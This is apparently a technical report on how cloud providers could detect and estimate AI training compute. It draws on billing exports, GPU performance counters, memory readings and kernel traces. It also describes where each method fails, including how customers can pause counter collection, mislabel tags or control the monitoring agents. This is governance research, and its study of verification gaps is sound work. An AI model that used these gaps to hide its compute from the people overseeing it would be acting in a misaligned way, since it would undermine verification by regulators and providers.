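| What the customer did | Assumed utilization | Total compute | Largest training run |
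|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 34% | 8.7 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Twenty equal training runs, side by side | 34% | 8.7 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| A chatbot serving the public | 15% | 3.8 × 10^24 | None |
| Nothing, because the software wasn't ready | 0% | 0 | None |

In the first case, the provider can't be sure whether the run exceeds the European systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, because the estimate is below it at 34% utilization and above it at 40%. In the second, every run is above 10^23 and far below 10^25. The chatbot uses a lot of compute, but none of it is for training.

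Some details on the bill can indicate whether the customer is more likely to be training a model or serving users. Heim and Egan note that large training runs need many chips with fast connections between them, whereas a company can spread copies of a finished model across several data centres. If all 1,250 servers are in one zone and of a type built for large clusters, a single training run becomes more plausible. If the number of servers rises every morning and falls every night, the customer is probably serving users. However, a company that reserves a fixed block of machines for its chatbot would not show this daily pattern, and it could also run the chatbot on a training cluster.

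Data transfer charges help a little, because a public service sends answers to its users, which may show up as steady outgoing traffic on the account. But AWS leaves the server field blank for data transfers, so the analyst can't tell from the export which machines sent the data.

A provider may learn more from negotiating a sale than from its billing records. In 2023, according to Heim and Egan, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them, and a run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $350 million at $5 per GPU-hour. A provider is likely to ask what such an order is for. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $35 million, still a large order but one more companies could place.

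Customers sometimes state what a machine is for in its tags, which are labels that many providers offer so that customers can divide costs among teams. FOCUS includes these tags in the billing record. A tag such as "pretraining" would identify the machine's purpose if it were accurate, but customers can write anything in a tag.

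## Utilization and hardware performance counters

To check whether a rented GPU did any work, operators usually look first at GPU utilization. NVML calculates it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel (a single program launched on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication) was running. Each value covers between a sixth of a second and one second, according to NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*.

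GPU utilization does not measure how much of the GPU a kernel uses. If a customer runs a small kernel on one of an H100's 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) for a full second, utilization for that second is 100% even though the other 131 SMs are idle. Low readings are more informative, because a GPU that shows 0% for a week has not been used for training.

SM utilization, which measures how many of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) are active, follows the real load more closely than the ordinary utilization figure. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, compared both measures with power draw, using four weeks of readings from 208 H100s at a German university. The correlation with power was 0.95 for SM utilization and 0.79 for the ordinary figure.

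### What each counter measures

Hardware performance counters are circuits on the GPU that count events, such as the clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working. DCGM turns these counts into percentages and rates, which NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines along these lines:

| Counter | What DCGM reports |
|---|---|
| SM active | Share of time in which an SM held at least one warp (a group of 32 threads that run together), averaged over all SMs |
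| SM occupancy | Warps present on the SMs, as a share of the most they can hold |
| Tensor active | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were working |
| FP64, FP32 and FP16 active | Share of cycles in which the SMs' ordinary arithmetic units were working on 64-bit, 32-bit or 16-bit numbers |
| HBM active (NVIDIA's "DRAM active") | Share of cycles in which data moved into or out of the GPU's memory |
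| PCIe bytes | Bytes per second between the GPU and the rest of the server |
| NVLink bytes | Bytes per second between the GPU and other GPUs |

On recent chips, DCGM can also divide tensor activity by number format, for example into 16-bit floating-point, 8-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer work.

Several of these readings are easy to misinterpret. A warp that is waiting for data still counts towards SM active, so a high value doesn't prove the GPU is calculating. NVIDIA considers an SM active value of at least 80% necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the GPU. HBM active peaks at about 80% in practice, so a reading of 70% is already close to the limit.

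Tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the SMs ran their tensor cores at full rate, that all of them did so for a fifth of the time, or that every SM ran its tensor cores steadily at 20%. An SM active value near 100% would rule out the first explanation. All the readings are averages over an interval, so a gigabyte sent in one burst gives the same reading as a gigabyte sent evenly over the same second.

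### How the GPU collects the readings

An H100 has 2,785 raw counters, according to *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), but a GPU can't record every combination of them at once. DCGM can collect SM activity and tensor activity together on the T4, for example, but not on the older V100. When an operator requests an incompatible set, DCGM switches between groups of counters and estimates each value from the samples it gets. If the operator also requests very frequent readings, some come back as zero. An analyst who sees isolated zeroes should therefore rule out this cause before concluding the GPU was idle.

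DCGM takes a reading every second by default and can take one as often as every 100 milliseconds. That is fast enough to show activity rising and falling within a five-second training step. Many operators store readings less often to save space. Wassermann and colleagues stored theirs once a minute.

Customers can interrupt collection when they debug their own software. Engineers speed up code with profilers such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, which can need the same counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA advises them to pause DCGM's collection first. The pause affects every GPU that the same DCGM process monitors, and the counters return blank values until someone resumes collection. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* gives similar advice, because the default monitoring on some of its GPU types can stop a profiler from working. A gap in the record may therefore mean that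 the customer was fixing slow code, and a provider can't easily distinguish this from an attempt to hide something.

These conflicts may become rarer. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML has offered many of the same readings through a newer interface called GPM. Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference between GPM and either DCGM or the Nsight profilers.

### Estimating operations from tensor activity

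A provider that has the tensor counter no longer needs to assume a utilization rate, as it does when it works from a bill. It can estimate the operations directly:

operations = tensor activity × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock) × peak operations per second × seconds × number of GPUs

The formula includes clock speed because GPUs lower it to limit heat and power, and a slower chip does less work per second even if its tensor cores are active for the same share of cycles. The commonly cited H100 peak of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic assumes that 132 SMs each perform 4,096 operations per cycle at the maximum clock speed of 1,830 million cycles per second.

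Suppose the 512 H100s in the one-day job averaged 40% tensor activity and a clock speed of 1,550 MHz. They would have run at about 34% of their peak throughput, which gives 1.5 × 10^22 operations, the same as the earlier estimate from the bill.

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, developed this method at NVIDIA to find inefficient jobs. Their tests also show where the estimate can go wrong:

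| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown number format | Too high or too low | An H100's peak is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and half as high in TF32, a format that stands in for 32-bit numbers |
| Padding, when a matrix doesn't fill the fixed-size tiles that the kernel works on | Too high | Typically 2–3% for large, well-aligned matrices, but above 50% for some small ones |
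| Repeated work, when software recalculates results to save memory | Too high, if only useful operations count | About a third more operations in a typical case |
| Clock readings that capture only single moments | Too high or too low | Under a quarter of a percentage point over 50 minutes of steady work |
| Using the H100's general maximum clock of 1,980 MHz in place of the tensor cores' 1,830 | Too low | About 8% |
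| Work outside the tensor cores | Too low | About 0.2% for a typical language-model layer, but possibly nearly everything in a physics simulation |

The number format matters most for compute accounting, because a count of operations depends on it. Pedersen and colleagues' measure doesn't require the format, which they present as an advantage, and it is one for judging efficiency. The 512 GPUs would have performed 3.0 × 10^22 operations if all the work had been in 8-bit arithmetic, and 0.7 × 10^22 if it had all been in TF32. The separate tensor counters for each format narrow this range, although NVIDIA's software libraries sometimes carry out TF32 work on the 16-bit circuits.

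Clock changes can also cause a large error if the analyst ignores them. If a GPU works for 30 seconds at 1,980 MHz and then idles for 30 seconds at 345 MHz, 85% of its cycles occur in the busy half-minute, so a counter that measures shares of cycles can read 85% for a GPU that worked half the time. When Wassermann and colleagues corrected for clock speed and idle time, the average gap between their SM utilization figures and Nsight Compute's fell from 28 percentage points to 2.3. This problem should affect long training runs less than a service with irregular demand, because long training runs keep the clock fairly steady.

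### How well the estimate works on real jobs

Developers often calculate a similar figure themselves, called model FLOP utilization (MFU). They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations the model should need per token, then divide by the hardware's peak operations per second. Pedersen and colleagues compared their counter-based estimate with the MFU reported for 608 training jobs, each run on between 8 and 5,888 H100s.

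The two averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two values for individual jobs agreed much less closely. The mean error was 6.2 percentage points, a quarter of the average, and the correlation was only 0.53. Pedersen and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to software that miscounted operations in unusual model designs. Without the 82 affected jobs, the correlation rose to 0.78, the figure they give in their abstract.

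In one of those jobs, the developers' software had reported 54% where the counters showed 26%. The corrected figure was 18%, so the counters were much closer but still 8 points too high. The two miscounts don't obviously explain why the 16-GPU jobs were also off by an average of 12 points.

The results were better for large jobs, which matter most to regulators. For groups of jobs on 768 GPUs or more, the average error was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points, or roughly 2% to 12% of the compute reported. Thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 are a factor of ten apart, so errors of this size would rarely put a run on the wrong side of one. However, all 608 jobs came from one research group inside a company that had no reason to distort its own monitoring data.

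An analyst who assumed 34% utilization for every job in the study, instead of measuring it, would have overestimated the average job's compute by more than a third.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Two GPUs can both be busy, one held back by its arithmetic units and the other by its memory. The relevant quantity is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses it to calculate the fastest speed a program could reach:

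maximum speed = the lower of (peak operations per second) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations and move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the two limits meet at about 295 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, meaning that the tensor cores wait for data, and one that performs more is compute-bound. The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, which slopes upward and then goes flat.

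Language models can be limited by either memory bandwidth or compute. With 16-bit weights, the GPU reads two bytes for each weight and performs two operations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. When it generates text for a single user, it must reread all the weights for every new token, so the arithmetic intensity is about 1 operation per byte. That limits an H100 to around 0.3% of its peak compute throughput.

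If the GPU serves 64 users together, each weight it reads can be used for 64 tokens, and the limit rises to about 22%. A prompt of 2,000 tokens is different because all its tokens are available at the start. The GPU can process them together, at around 2,000 operations per byte. Training also handles thousands of tokens at a time. (These figures leave out the other data a model has to read, which lowers the intensity.)

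Developers can get the arithmetic intensity of each kernel from Nsight Compute, as *Optimas* (2026) describes. A provider can make a rougher estimate from two DCGM counters. If the 512 GPUs show 40% HBM activity while running at 34% of peak compute, each performs about 335 trillion operations and moves about 1.3 trillion bytes per second, which is about 250 operations per byte. At that intensity, the roofline would allow more than twice the speed they achieved. Something else, such as communication with other GPUs, is probably slowing them down part of the time.

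### Readings from four kinds of work

The following values are invented, but they are plausible for a well-run job of each kind:

| Work | GPU utilization | SM active | Tensor active | HBM active | FP64 active | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | 99% | 85% | 40% | 40% | 0% | Heavy, repeating with each step |
| Processing prompts | 98% | 90% | 55% | 30% | 0% | Heavy if the model is split across GPUs |
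| Generating tokens | 98% | 80% | 8% | 70% | 0% | Lighter, in small exchanges |
| Physics simulation | 97% | 85% | 0% | 60% | 30% | Depends on the program |

GPU utilization is useless for telling these apart, and SM activity is little better.

The training row suggests large matrix multiplications and regular communication among the GPUs. It doesn't show whether the customer is training a new model or fine-tuning an existing one. Reinforcement learning would be harder to recognise, since it alternates between this pattern and the pattern for generating tokens.

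Processing prompts produces high tensor activity, as training does, because the GPU handles many tokens at once. A company that summarises millions of documents could keep tensor activity high all day. Some services process prompts and generate answers on the same GPUs. If such a service spent two-thirds of each minute on prompts and a third on answers, its one-minute averages would be 39% for tensor activity and 43% for HBM, nearly the same as for training. The provider would need faster sampling or network records to distinguish this service from training.

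Token generation produces more distinctive readings, with memory bandwidth almost at its limit and the tensor cores mostly idle. These readings also roughly indicate how many users the GPU is serving. At full clock speed with 16-bit weights, 8% tensor activity and 70% HBM activity imply about 34 operations per byte, which is consistent with a batch of about 34 users. The true number could be lower because padding inflates tensor activity when batches are small.

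FP64 activity is a good sign of scientific computing, which, unlike AI models, often needs 64-bit precision. The Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard, uses the FP64 counter to label jobs as scientific computing on its monitoring dashboard, according to its *DCGM Metrics Reference*. But a job without FP64 activity may still be scientific computing, because many simulations run in 32-bit arithmetic. Some simulations also use the tensor cores, which can multiply 64-bit matrices on chips such as the H100. Researchers have also trained classifiers to recognise combinations of such readings.

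### The cost of kernel-level profiling

DCGM's averages cover everything that ran during an interval. A profiler such as Nsight Compute measures each kernel separately and in far more detail. Its fullest preset collects more than 1,200 counters, according to *Optimas*. The GPU can't record them all at once, so the profiler runs the same kernel several times and collects a different set on each pass, as *KEET* (2026) explains. In another mode, it repeats the whole program. In *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), collecting 20 metrics this way took between four and eight complete runs.

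This repetition can make profiling extremely slow. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports that Wave, a research system that uses Nsight Compute to check claims about a model's size, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to running time. At that rate, an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours, which no customer would accept as routine monitoring. DCGM's continuous counters add very little overhead by comparison.

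Profiling could still be practical as a spot check. The research code in sept-usc's *Wave* tests a model's minimum size with data from two generated tokens. Even if profiling made generation 54 times slower, a sample that small might take only seconds or minutes. The customer would have to let someone run the profiler, though, and would know when the check was happening.

Nsight Compute also changes the conditions it measures. By default, it fixes the GPU's clock at a lower speed to make results repeatable. In tests in *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), this made some kernels on a GB200 take more than 1.8 times as long. One kernel used 86% of a cache's capacity at the fixed clock and 67% at nearly full speed, so an investigator can't compare the profiler's percentages directly with DCGM's. Users can turn off the clock control, and in *Over the Memory Wall,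 Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) this brought kernel times close to those from Nsight Systems, a lighter tracing tool. Even then, the profiler has to repeat each kernel.

### What operators collect continuously

NVIDIA supplies an exporter that sends DCGM readings to a monitoring database. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists the standard configuration, which includes GPU utilization, tensor activity, HBM activity, the SM clock, and PCIe and NVLink traffic. An operator who keeps these defaults already stores everything needed to estimate operations except the number format. SM active, SM occupancy and the FP64, FP32 and FP16 counters are optional. Without the FP64 counter, the physics simulation in the table would look rather like a server generating tokens, because both combine heavy memory traffic with little tensor activity.

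Other products have different defaults. Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for sharing GPU clusters, hides these detailed metrics until an administrator enables them, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*. Customers can configure the Ops Agent to collect either of two sets of DCGM metrics, according to Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*. In both cases, collection depends on software that the customer may control.

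Operators generally save profilers for faults and slow jobs. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics team whose continuous counters showed surprisingly low tensor activity during a training run on 256 H100s. The counters didn't reveal the cause, so the team recorded a detailed trace with PyTorch's profiler and found that someone had left a debugging option on, which added slow checks to every exchange between GPUs. Turning the option off made the GPUs 2.5 times as efficient.

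Chips from other makers have their own counters. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* includes, for each kernel, the cycles in which groups of threads were stalled on memory or unable to issue an instruction, which helps engineers see why a kernel is slow. Google's TPU readings include close equivalents to HBM and tensor activity. AWS has a separate monitoring tool for its Trainium AI chip that reports how busy each core is. An analyst can apply the same reasoning to all of them but needs each chip's definitions and peak rates. Pedersen and colleagues tested only NVIDIA's H100 and GB200, so their error figures may not hold for other hardware.

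## Memory readings and model size

A model normally has to fit in GPU memory to be trained or run, so a provider can work out the largest model that a customer's GPUs could hold. The provider can compare that limit with memory used, which NVML reports in megabytes. NVML's "memory utilization" is a different reading, the share of time the GPU spent reading or writing its memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* sampled memory used once a second without measurably slowing the job. Among the GPU readings that Google publishes, memory used still depends on an agent inside the customer's instance.

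### What training keeps in memory

Each model parameter is a number that takes two bytes in 16-bit form. Training a model takes far more memory than storing its parameters. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of GPT-2. Its 1.5 billion parameters take only 3 GB, but the standard software of the time could not train it on a single 32 GB GPU.

Most of the extra memory goes to the optimizer. Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance). In mixed-precision training, the GPUs run the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers for speed. The optimizer keeps its own copy of the weights and both averages in 32 bits, because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the total is:

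| What the GPUs store | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Momentum | 4 | 280 GB |
| Variance | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Two 80 GB GPUs could hold the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, but its full training state needs at least 14 GPUs, at 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (Fujii, Watanabe and Yokota, 2024) uses 18 bytes, because some developers, including those of Meta's Llama 3, add up gradients in 32 bits. The same model would then need 1,260 GB.

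The GPUs also have to store activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. Their size depends on how much text the GPUs process at once. For models built like Llama, Fujii and colleagues give this formula:

activation bytes per layer = s × b × h × (12 + 4k/a + 8f/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences processed together, h is the number of values that represent each token, and f is the width of the layer's largest matrices. The ratio k/a describes the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, with h = 8,192, f = 28,672 and k/a = 1/8. The bracket therefore equals 40.5, and a single sequence of 8,192 tokens takes about 217 GB across all layers.

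Developers can reduce activation memory by recalculating most activations during the backward pass instead of storing them. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that this cuts GPT-2's activations from 60 GB to 8 GB. Temporary buffers also take up memory, and fragmentation leaves some free memory in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, the researchers' jobs ran out of memory with more than 30% of it still free.

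### What inference keeps in memory

During inference, the GPUs hold the weights, the key-value cache and some working space, but no gradients or optimizer state. The cache stores results for the earlier tokens of each conversation so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. In the same Llama model, it takes about 0.33 MB per token, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens uses 1.3 GB. At that length, 100 simultaneous conversations use 131 GB, nearly as much as the weights.

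An 80 GB GPU that exchanges no data with other GPUs can serve a model of at most 40 billion parameters with 16-bit weights, or 160 billion with weights compressed to 4 bits.

### The largest model that fits

For training, the cluster's total memory limits the model's size. Sixty-four GPUs with 80 GB each have 5,120 GB, which can hold the training state of at most 320 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter. The provider can calculate this limit from the bill, which lists the number and type of GPUs, but a memory reading can lower it. If the 64 GPUs together never held more than 1,000 GB, the customer can't have trained the 70-billion-parameter model in the standard way, which needs 1,120 GB.

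The limit is most useful for small clusters. The 512 GPUs in the earlier example could hold the training state for 2.6 trillion parameters. The 38,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days could hold the training state for 190 trillion parameters, far more than any publicly described model has.

Most training runs also fall well short of the limit, because it assumes that the GPUs share a single copy of everything. In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy, so 64 GPUs have the same maximum model size as one, about 5 billion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO to remove these duplicates in stages. Splitting only the optimizer state among the 64 GPUs raises the maximum to 19 billion parameters. Splitting the gradients as well raises it to 36 billion, and splitting the weights too raises it to 320 billion. *Zero redundancy distributed learning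 with differential privacy* (2023) cites limits of 7.6, 14.4 and 128 billion for 64 older V100 GPUs, which match the same arithmetic for 32 GB cards.

Developers often combine data parallelism with tensor parallelism. Fujii and colleagues' formula for the memory on each GPU is then roughly:

bytes per GPU = (6 + 12/d) × parameters ÷ t

In this formula, t is the number of GPUs that share each layer and d is the number of copies of the model. With eight copies, each spread over eight GPUs, the 64 GPUs could train a model with about 85 billion parameters.

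Other choices change the number of bytes per parameter, and some raise the limit a great deal:

| Training method | Bytes of GPU memory per parameter | Limit for 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mixed precision with Adam | 16 | 320 billion |
| Gradients in 32 bits | 18 | 284 billion |
| Weights and gradients in 8 bits | 14 | 366 billion |
| Momentum and variance in 16 bits | 12 | 427 billion |
| Optimizer state in the server's ordinary memory | 4 | 1.3 trillion |
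| Nearly all weights frozen | About 2 | About 2.6 trillion |

Using 8-bit weights and gradients makes little difference because the optimizer accounts for 12 of the 16 bytes. Moving the optimizer's data off the GPU makes a bigger difference. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes ZeRO-Offload, which moves data and some computation to the server's CPUs, and ZeRO-Infinity, which also uses solid-state drives. A developer who also moves the weights off the GPU and brings them back a few layers at a time could exceed even the 1.3 trillion in the table.

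Offloading can be slow. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that in earlier systems, transfers between the GPU and the main processor took up to half the training time. Offloading would also produce heavy PCIe traffic, which a provider with the right counters could notice.

The last row applies to a common form of fine-tuning in which developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. The 70-billion-parameter model then needs little more than 140 GB before activations, so its memory reading could closely resemble that of a server answering users.

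A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The system still has to store every expert, so the limit applies to the total number of parameters, while computation depends on the few in use. A model with 300 billion parameters that uses 30 billion per token needs as much memory as an ordinary 300-billion-parameter model but only about a tenth of the computation per token. An analyst who estimated training compute from the model's memory use would overestimate the compute about tenfold.

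### Reserved memory and memory in use

Software often holds much more GPU memory than it is using, and NVML counts all the memory held. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) explains how this happens in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models. PyTorch reserves GPU memory in large segments and divides them among the arrays of numbers the program creates. When the program no longer needs an array, PyTorch marks its space as free but keeps the segment, because repeated requests to the driver would slow the program down.

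*Understanding the difference between the caching behavior of cuda caching allocator*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes a program that frees 60 GiB of memory. PyTorch keeps all of it until the program requests another 70 GiB and the GPU can't supply it. PyTorch then returns the unused memory to the GPU and tries again. Developers can also release the unused memory themselves with a command described in PyTorch's *torch.cuda.memory.empty_cache*, after which NVIDIA's monitoring tool shows it as free.

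The reading can therefore depend on details unrelated to the model's size. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the same arrays needed 196 MB or 118 MB of segments, depending only on when the program freed one of them. *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory rose in steps as a network grew, with long flat stretches between the steps. The simplest networks in the study had as few as 27 parameters, but none took less than 1,443 MB.

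Inference servers make the reading even less informative. vLLM, a popular open-source server, reserves 90% of each GPU's memory by default. That share covers the weights, activations and key-value cache, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. On an 80 GB GPU, the reading would be about 72 GB whether the model had 7 billion parameters (14 GB of weights) or 30 billion (60 GB). vLLM also tracks how full the cache is, according to *Interpret process_memory metrics available from /metrics endpoint*, but it publishes that figure in its own metrics, which a provider sees only if the customer shares them.

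AWS's *determine_available_memory design* describes a different default in the version of vLLM for Trainium chips, where the cache can use at most 30% of the server's memory budget. As long as the weights take up less than 70% of the budget, the server claims more memory for a larger model, and an analyst could estimate the size of the weights by subtracting the cache from the total claimed.

A customer can also reserve memory and leave it empty. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether data is in GPU memory. The test times calculations that run more slowly when the data is elsewhere. This research method requires the GPU to do extra work, and providers don't routinely collect such readings.

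### How accurately estimators predict memory

Operators want to know before a job starts how much memory it will need, because a job that runs out will crash. Shi and colleagues cite studies that attribute 9% of training failures in clusters at Microsoft and Meta to running out of memory. Their tool, xMem, runs the first three training steps on a CPU, records each memory request, and simulates how PyTorch would handle them on a GPU.

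Other estimators calculate memory use from the model's design or learn from past jobs. *GPU Memory Prediction for Multimodal Model Training* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2025) adds up the memory each layer needs in models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images. *SlimPack* (2025) uses a memory model to decide how to group training sequences of different lengths. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the existing simulator Calculon.

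| Estimator | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| xMem (Shi and colleagues) | 22 models on GPUs with 8 or 12 GB | Median of about 3% to 4% |
| DNNMem, an older tool that Shi and colleagues rebuilt | Most of the same models | Often 10% to 30% |
| FakeTensor, part of PyTorch (Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues) | 2,030 configurations of image models | Median of 1.16 GB, consistently too low; over 3.84 GB in 5% of runs |
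| GPUMemNet (Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues) | Artificial image and language models | Correct 8 GB range in 81% to 88% of cases |
| Layer-by-layer method (Jeong and colleagues) | Multimodal models | Average of 8.7% |
| *SlimPack* | A 13-billion-parameter Llama on 16 GPUs | Average of 1.6%, always too low |
| Calculon (Dong and colleagues) | Two small Qwen3 models, on eight GPUs and on eight Huawei Ascend chips | Average of 12.6% to 16.0% |

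The percentages aren't directly comparable. *SlimPack* has the lowest, but it measured only the memory in PyTorch's arrays, not the memory PyTorch held in reserve. Shi and colleagues compared their estimates with NVML readings taken every millisecond, which are closer to what a provider would see. But their results in the table come from single small GPUs, with language models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

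Dong and colleagues measured Calculon's error on the same jobs they had used to calibrate it, so its error would probably be larger on new jobs. In another of their tests, Calculon overestimated the memory use of several jobs by 13 to 29 GiB and ruled out 7 of 20 configurations that did fit in memory. Unfamiliar model designs also cause errors. GPUMemNet made its largest error on GPT-2, which contains a type of layer that was missing from GPUMemNet's training data.

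In 454 experiments on A100s and H100s, Fujii and colleagues found that no job ran out of memory when their formulas predicted it would use less than 80% of the GPU's capacity. If the developer with 64 GPUs stayed below 80%, the limit would fall from 320 billion parameters to 256 billion, and activations would reduce it further.

All these tools predict a known model's memory use. A provider who wants to learn a model's size has to infer it from memory use, which is much harder because many different jobs produce the same reading. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and its training state takes 24 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. Activations raise the total to 84 GB if the developer stores them all, or 32 GB if the software recalculates most of them. Dividing these totals by 16 bytes gives upper limits of 5.3 billion and 2 billion parameters.

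### How memory changes during a job

At the start of a training job, memory use rises as the program loads the weights. It rises again when the program creates the gradients and optimizer state, and then levels off. Shi and colleagues found that it stabilises by the second or third step. If a step lasts five seconds, an agent that samples once a minute may miss the second rise.

With readings every second, an analyst could compare memory use before and after the training software sets aside space for the optimizer. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would rise from 140 GB to at least 1,120 GB, a much larger jump than loading a model for inference would normally cause. The jump may not be visible in practice, because some training software sets aside this space while it is still loading the weights.

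After that, the reading usually stays flat even though the memory in use rises and falls within every step, because PyTorch keeps the memory that the program frees. Memory readings are therefore a poor way to count training steps.

An inference server that reserves its share of memory at startup also produces a flat reading, whether it has one user or a thousand. If the server requests memory only as needed, the reading grows as more users arrive or conversations get longer. It may not fall when users leave, so a busy hour in the afternoon could keep it high all night.

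Training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the training state that let a job resume after a failure. GPU memory use hardly changes during a save because the original data stays in place. But some programs first gather the pieces of a split model on one GPU, which can briefly raise memory use on that GPU.

The size of a saved checkpoint is more revealing. A checkpoint needs the 32-bit weights, momentum and variance but not the gradients, so it takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the customer writes 840 GB to the provider's storage every few hours, the provider could divide that by 12 bytes to estimate the number of parameters. But 840 GB could also be the 16-bit weights of a 420-billion-parameter model, saved without the optimizer state.

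## Kernel and communication traces

A kernel trace is a time-stamped list of the kernels that ran on a GPU, with the name, duration and launch size (the number of thread groups, called blocks) of each. An analyst with a full trace can often work out how many layers a model has and how wide they are, which a memory reading cannot show. Cloud providers don't routinely collect full kernel traces, but some collect a narrower record by default, covering the data exchanges among a customer's GPUs.

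### One transformer layer

Large language models consist mainly of transformer layers, which share one design and run one after another. Suppose a customer feeds a prompt of 2,048 tokens to a model with 8 billion parameters, built like the small version of Llama 3. On an H100 performing about 600 trillion operations per second, the four large matrix multiplications in each layer would look roughly like this:

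| Purpose | Output matrix | Blocks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the attention inputs | 2,048 × 6,144 | 768 | 0.17 ms |
| Combine the attention results | 2,048 × 4,096 | 512 | 0.11 ms |
| Expand each token's values | 2,048 × 28,672 | 3,584 | 0.80 ms |
| Compress them again | 2,048 × 4,096 | 512 | 0.40 ms |

The attention calculation and several short kernels come in between. The sequence repeats 32 times, once for each layer, so the analyst can find the number of layers by counting the repeats. In a training job, the trace would also contain the backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse, and the optimizer step.

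The width can be calculated from the block count and the duration. In this example, each block computes a tile of 128 by 128 numbers, a size that often appears in the kernel's name. The second multiplication launches 512 blocks, so its output has about 8.4 million entries. That matches either 2,048 tokens in a layer 4,096 wide or 1,024 tokens in a layer 8,192 wide. The duration distinguishes the two, because the wider layer would need twice as many operations.

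The analyst can calculate from the widths that the four multiplications use 218 million weights per layer, or 7.0 billion across the 32 layers. Most of the remaining billion are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The 7.0 billion figure is a much closer estimate of the total than the upper limit from a memory reading.

Real traces are often messier. Compilers merge several small kernels into one, and some fast kernels launch one block for each SM regardless of the size of the matrix. If eight GPUs share each layer, a trace from one of them shows only its portion of each matrix. Even a perfect trace contains no weights or training data.

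### Who can record a kernel trace

When a customer rents whole GPUs, the customer's driver launches the kernels. The provider can't read kernel names or timings from the management controller or the network switches, and the metrics that Google Cloud documents for its reserved AI machines include no comparable data.

The customer can record a trace with NVIDIA's Nsight Systems or PyTorch's profiler. *StriaTrace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tools reduce performance by 10% to 20%, so engineers turn them on only when they need them. With optional settings switched on, PyTorch's profiler also records the exact shape of each matrix and the line of source code that requested it, which makes the trace close to customer content.

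A provider is most likely to receive a trace during a support case, when a customer records a few steps of a slow job and agrees to send the file to the provider's engineers. Because training steps repeat, even a short recording can reveal the model's design. But the customer chooses what to record and when, so traces would be a poor way to check on a customer with something to hide.

Providers can find some serious faults without a trace. *Taming the stragglers* (Ahmed and Kumar, 2025) describes a job that the AI company Magic was running on 8,000 of Google's GPUs. The job ran badly for 40 hours, and Google found the slow nodes with an automated detector that passively observes how nodes communicate.

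This changes when the provider runs the model itself. StriaTrace, which Wu and colleagues built at Alibaba, continuously records kernels and memory copies for two large language-model services, reducing performance by about 1%. It had been running for six months on more than 1,700 instances, handling 180 million requests a day. To save bandwidth, it sends detailed records to the central system only when something looks abnormal.

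Alibaba could do this because it controlled the serving software. A company renting out bare GPUs doesn't control that software, but Wu and colleagues' result suggests that performance overhead alone will not keep kernel tracing rare.

### Recovering a model's design

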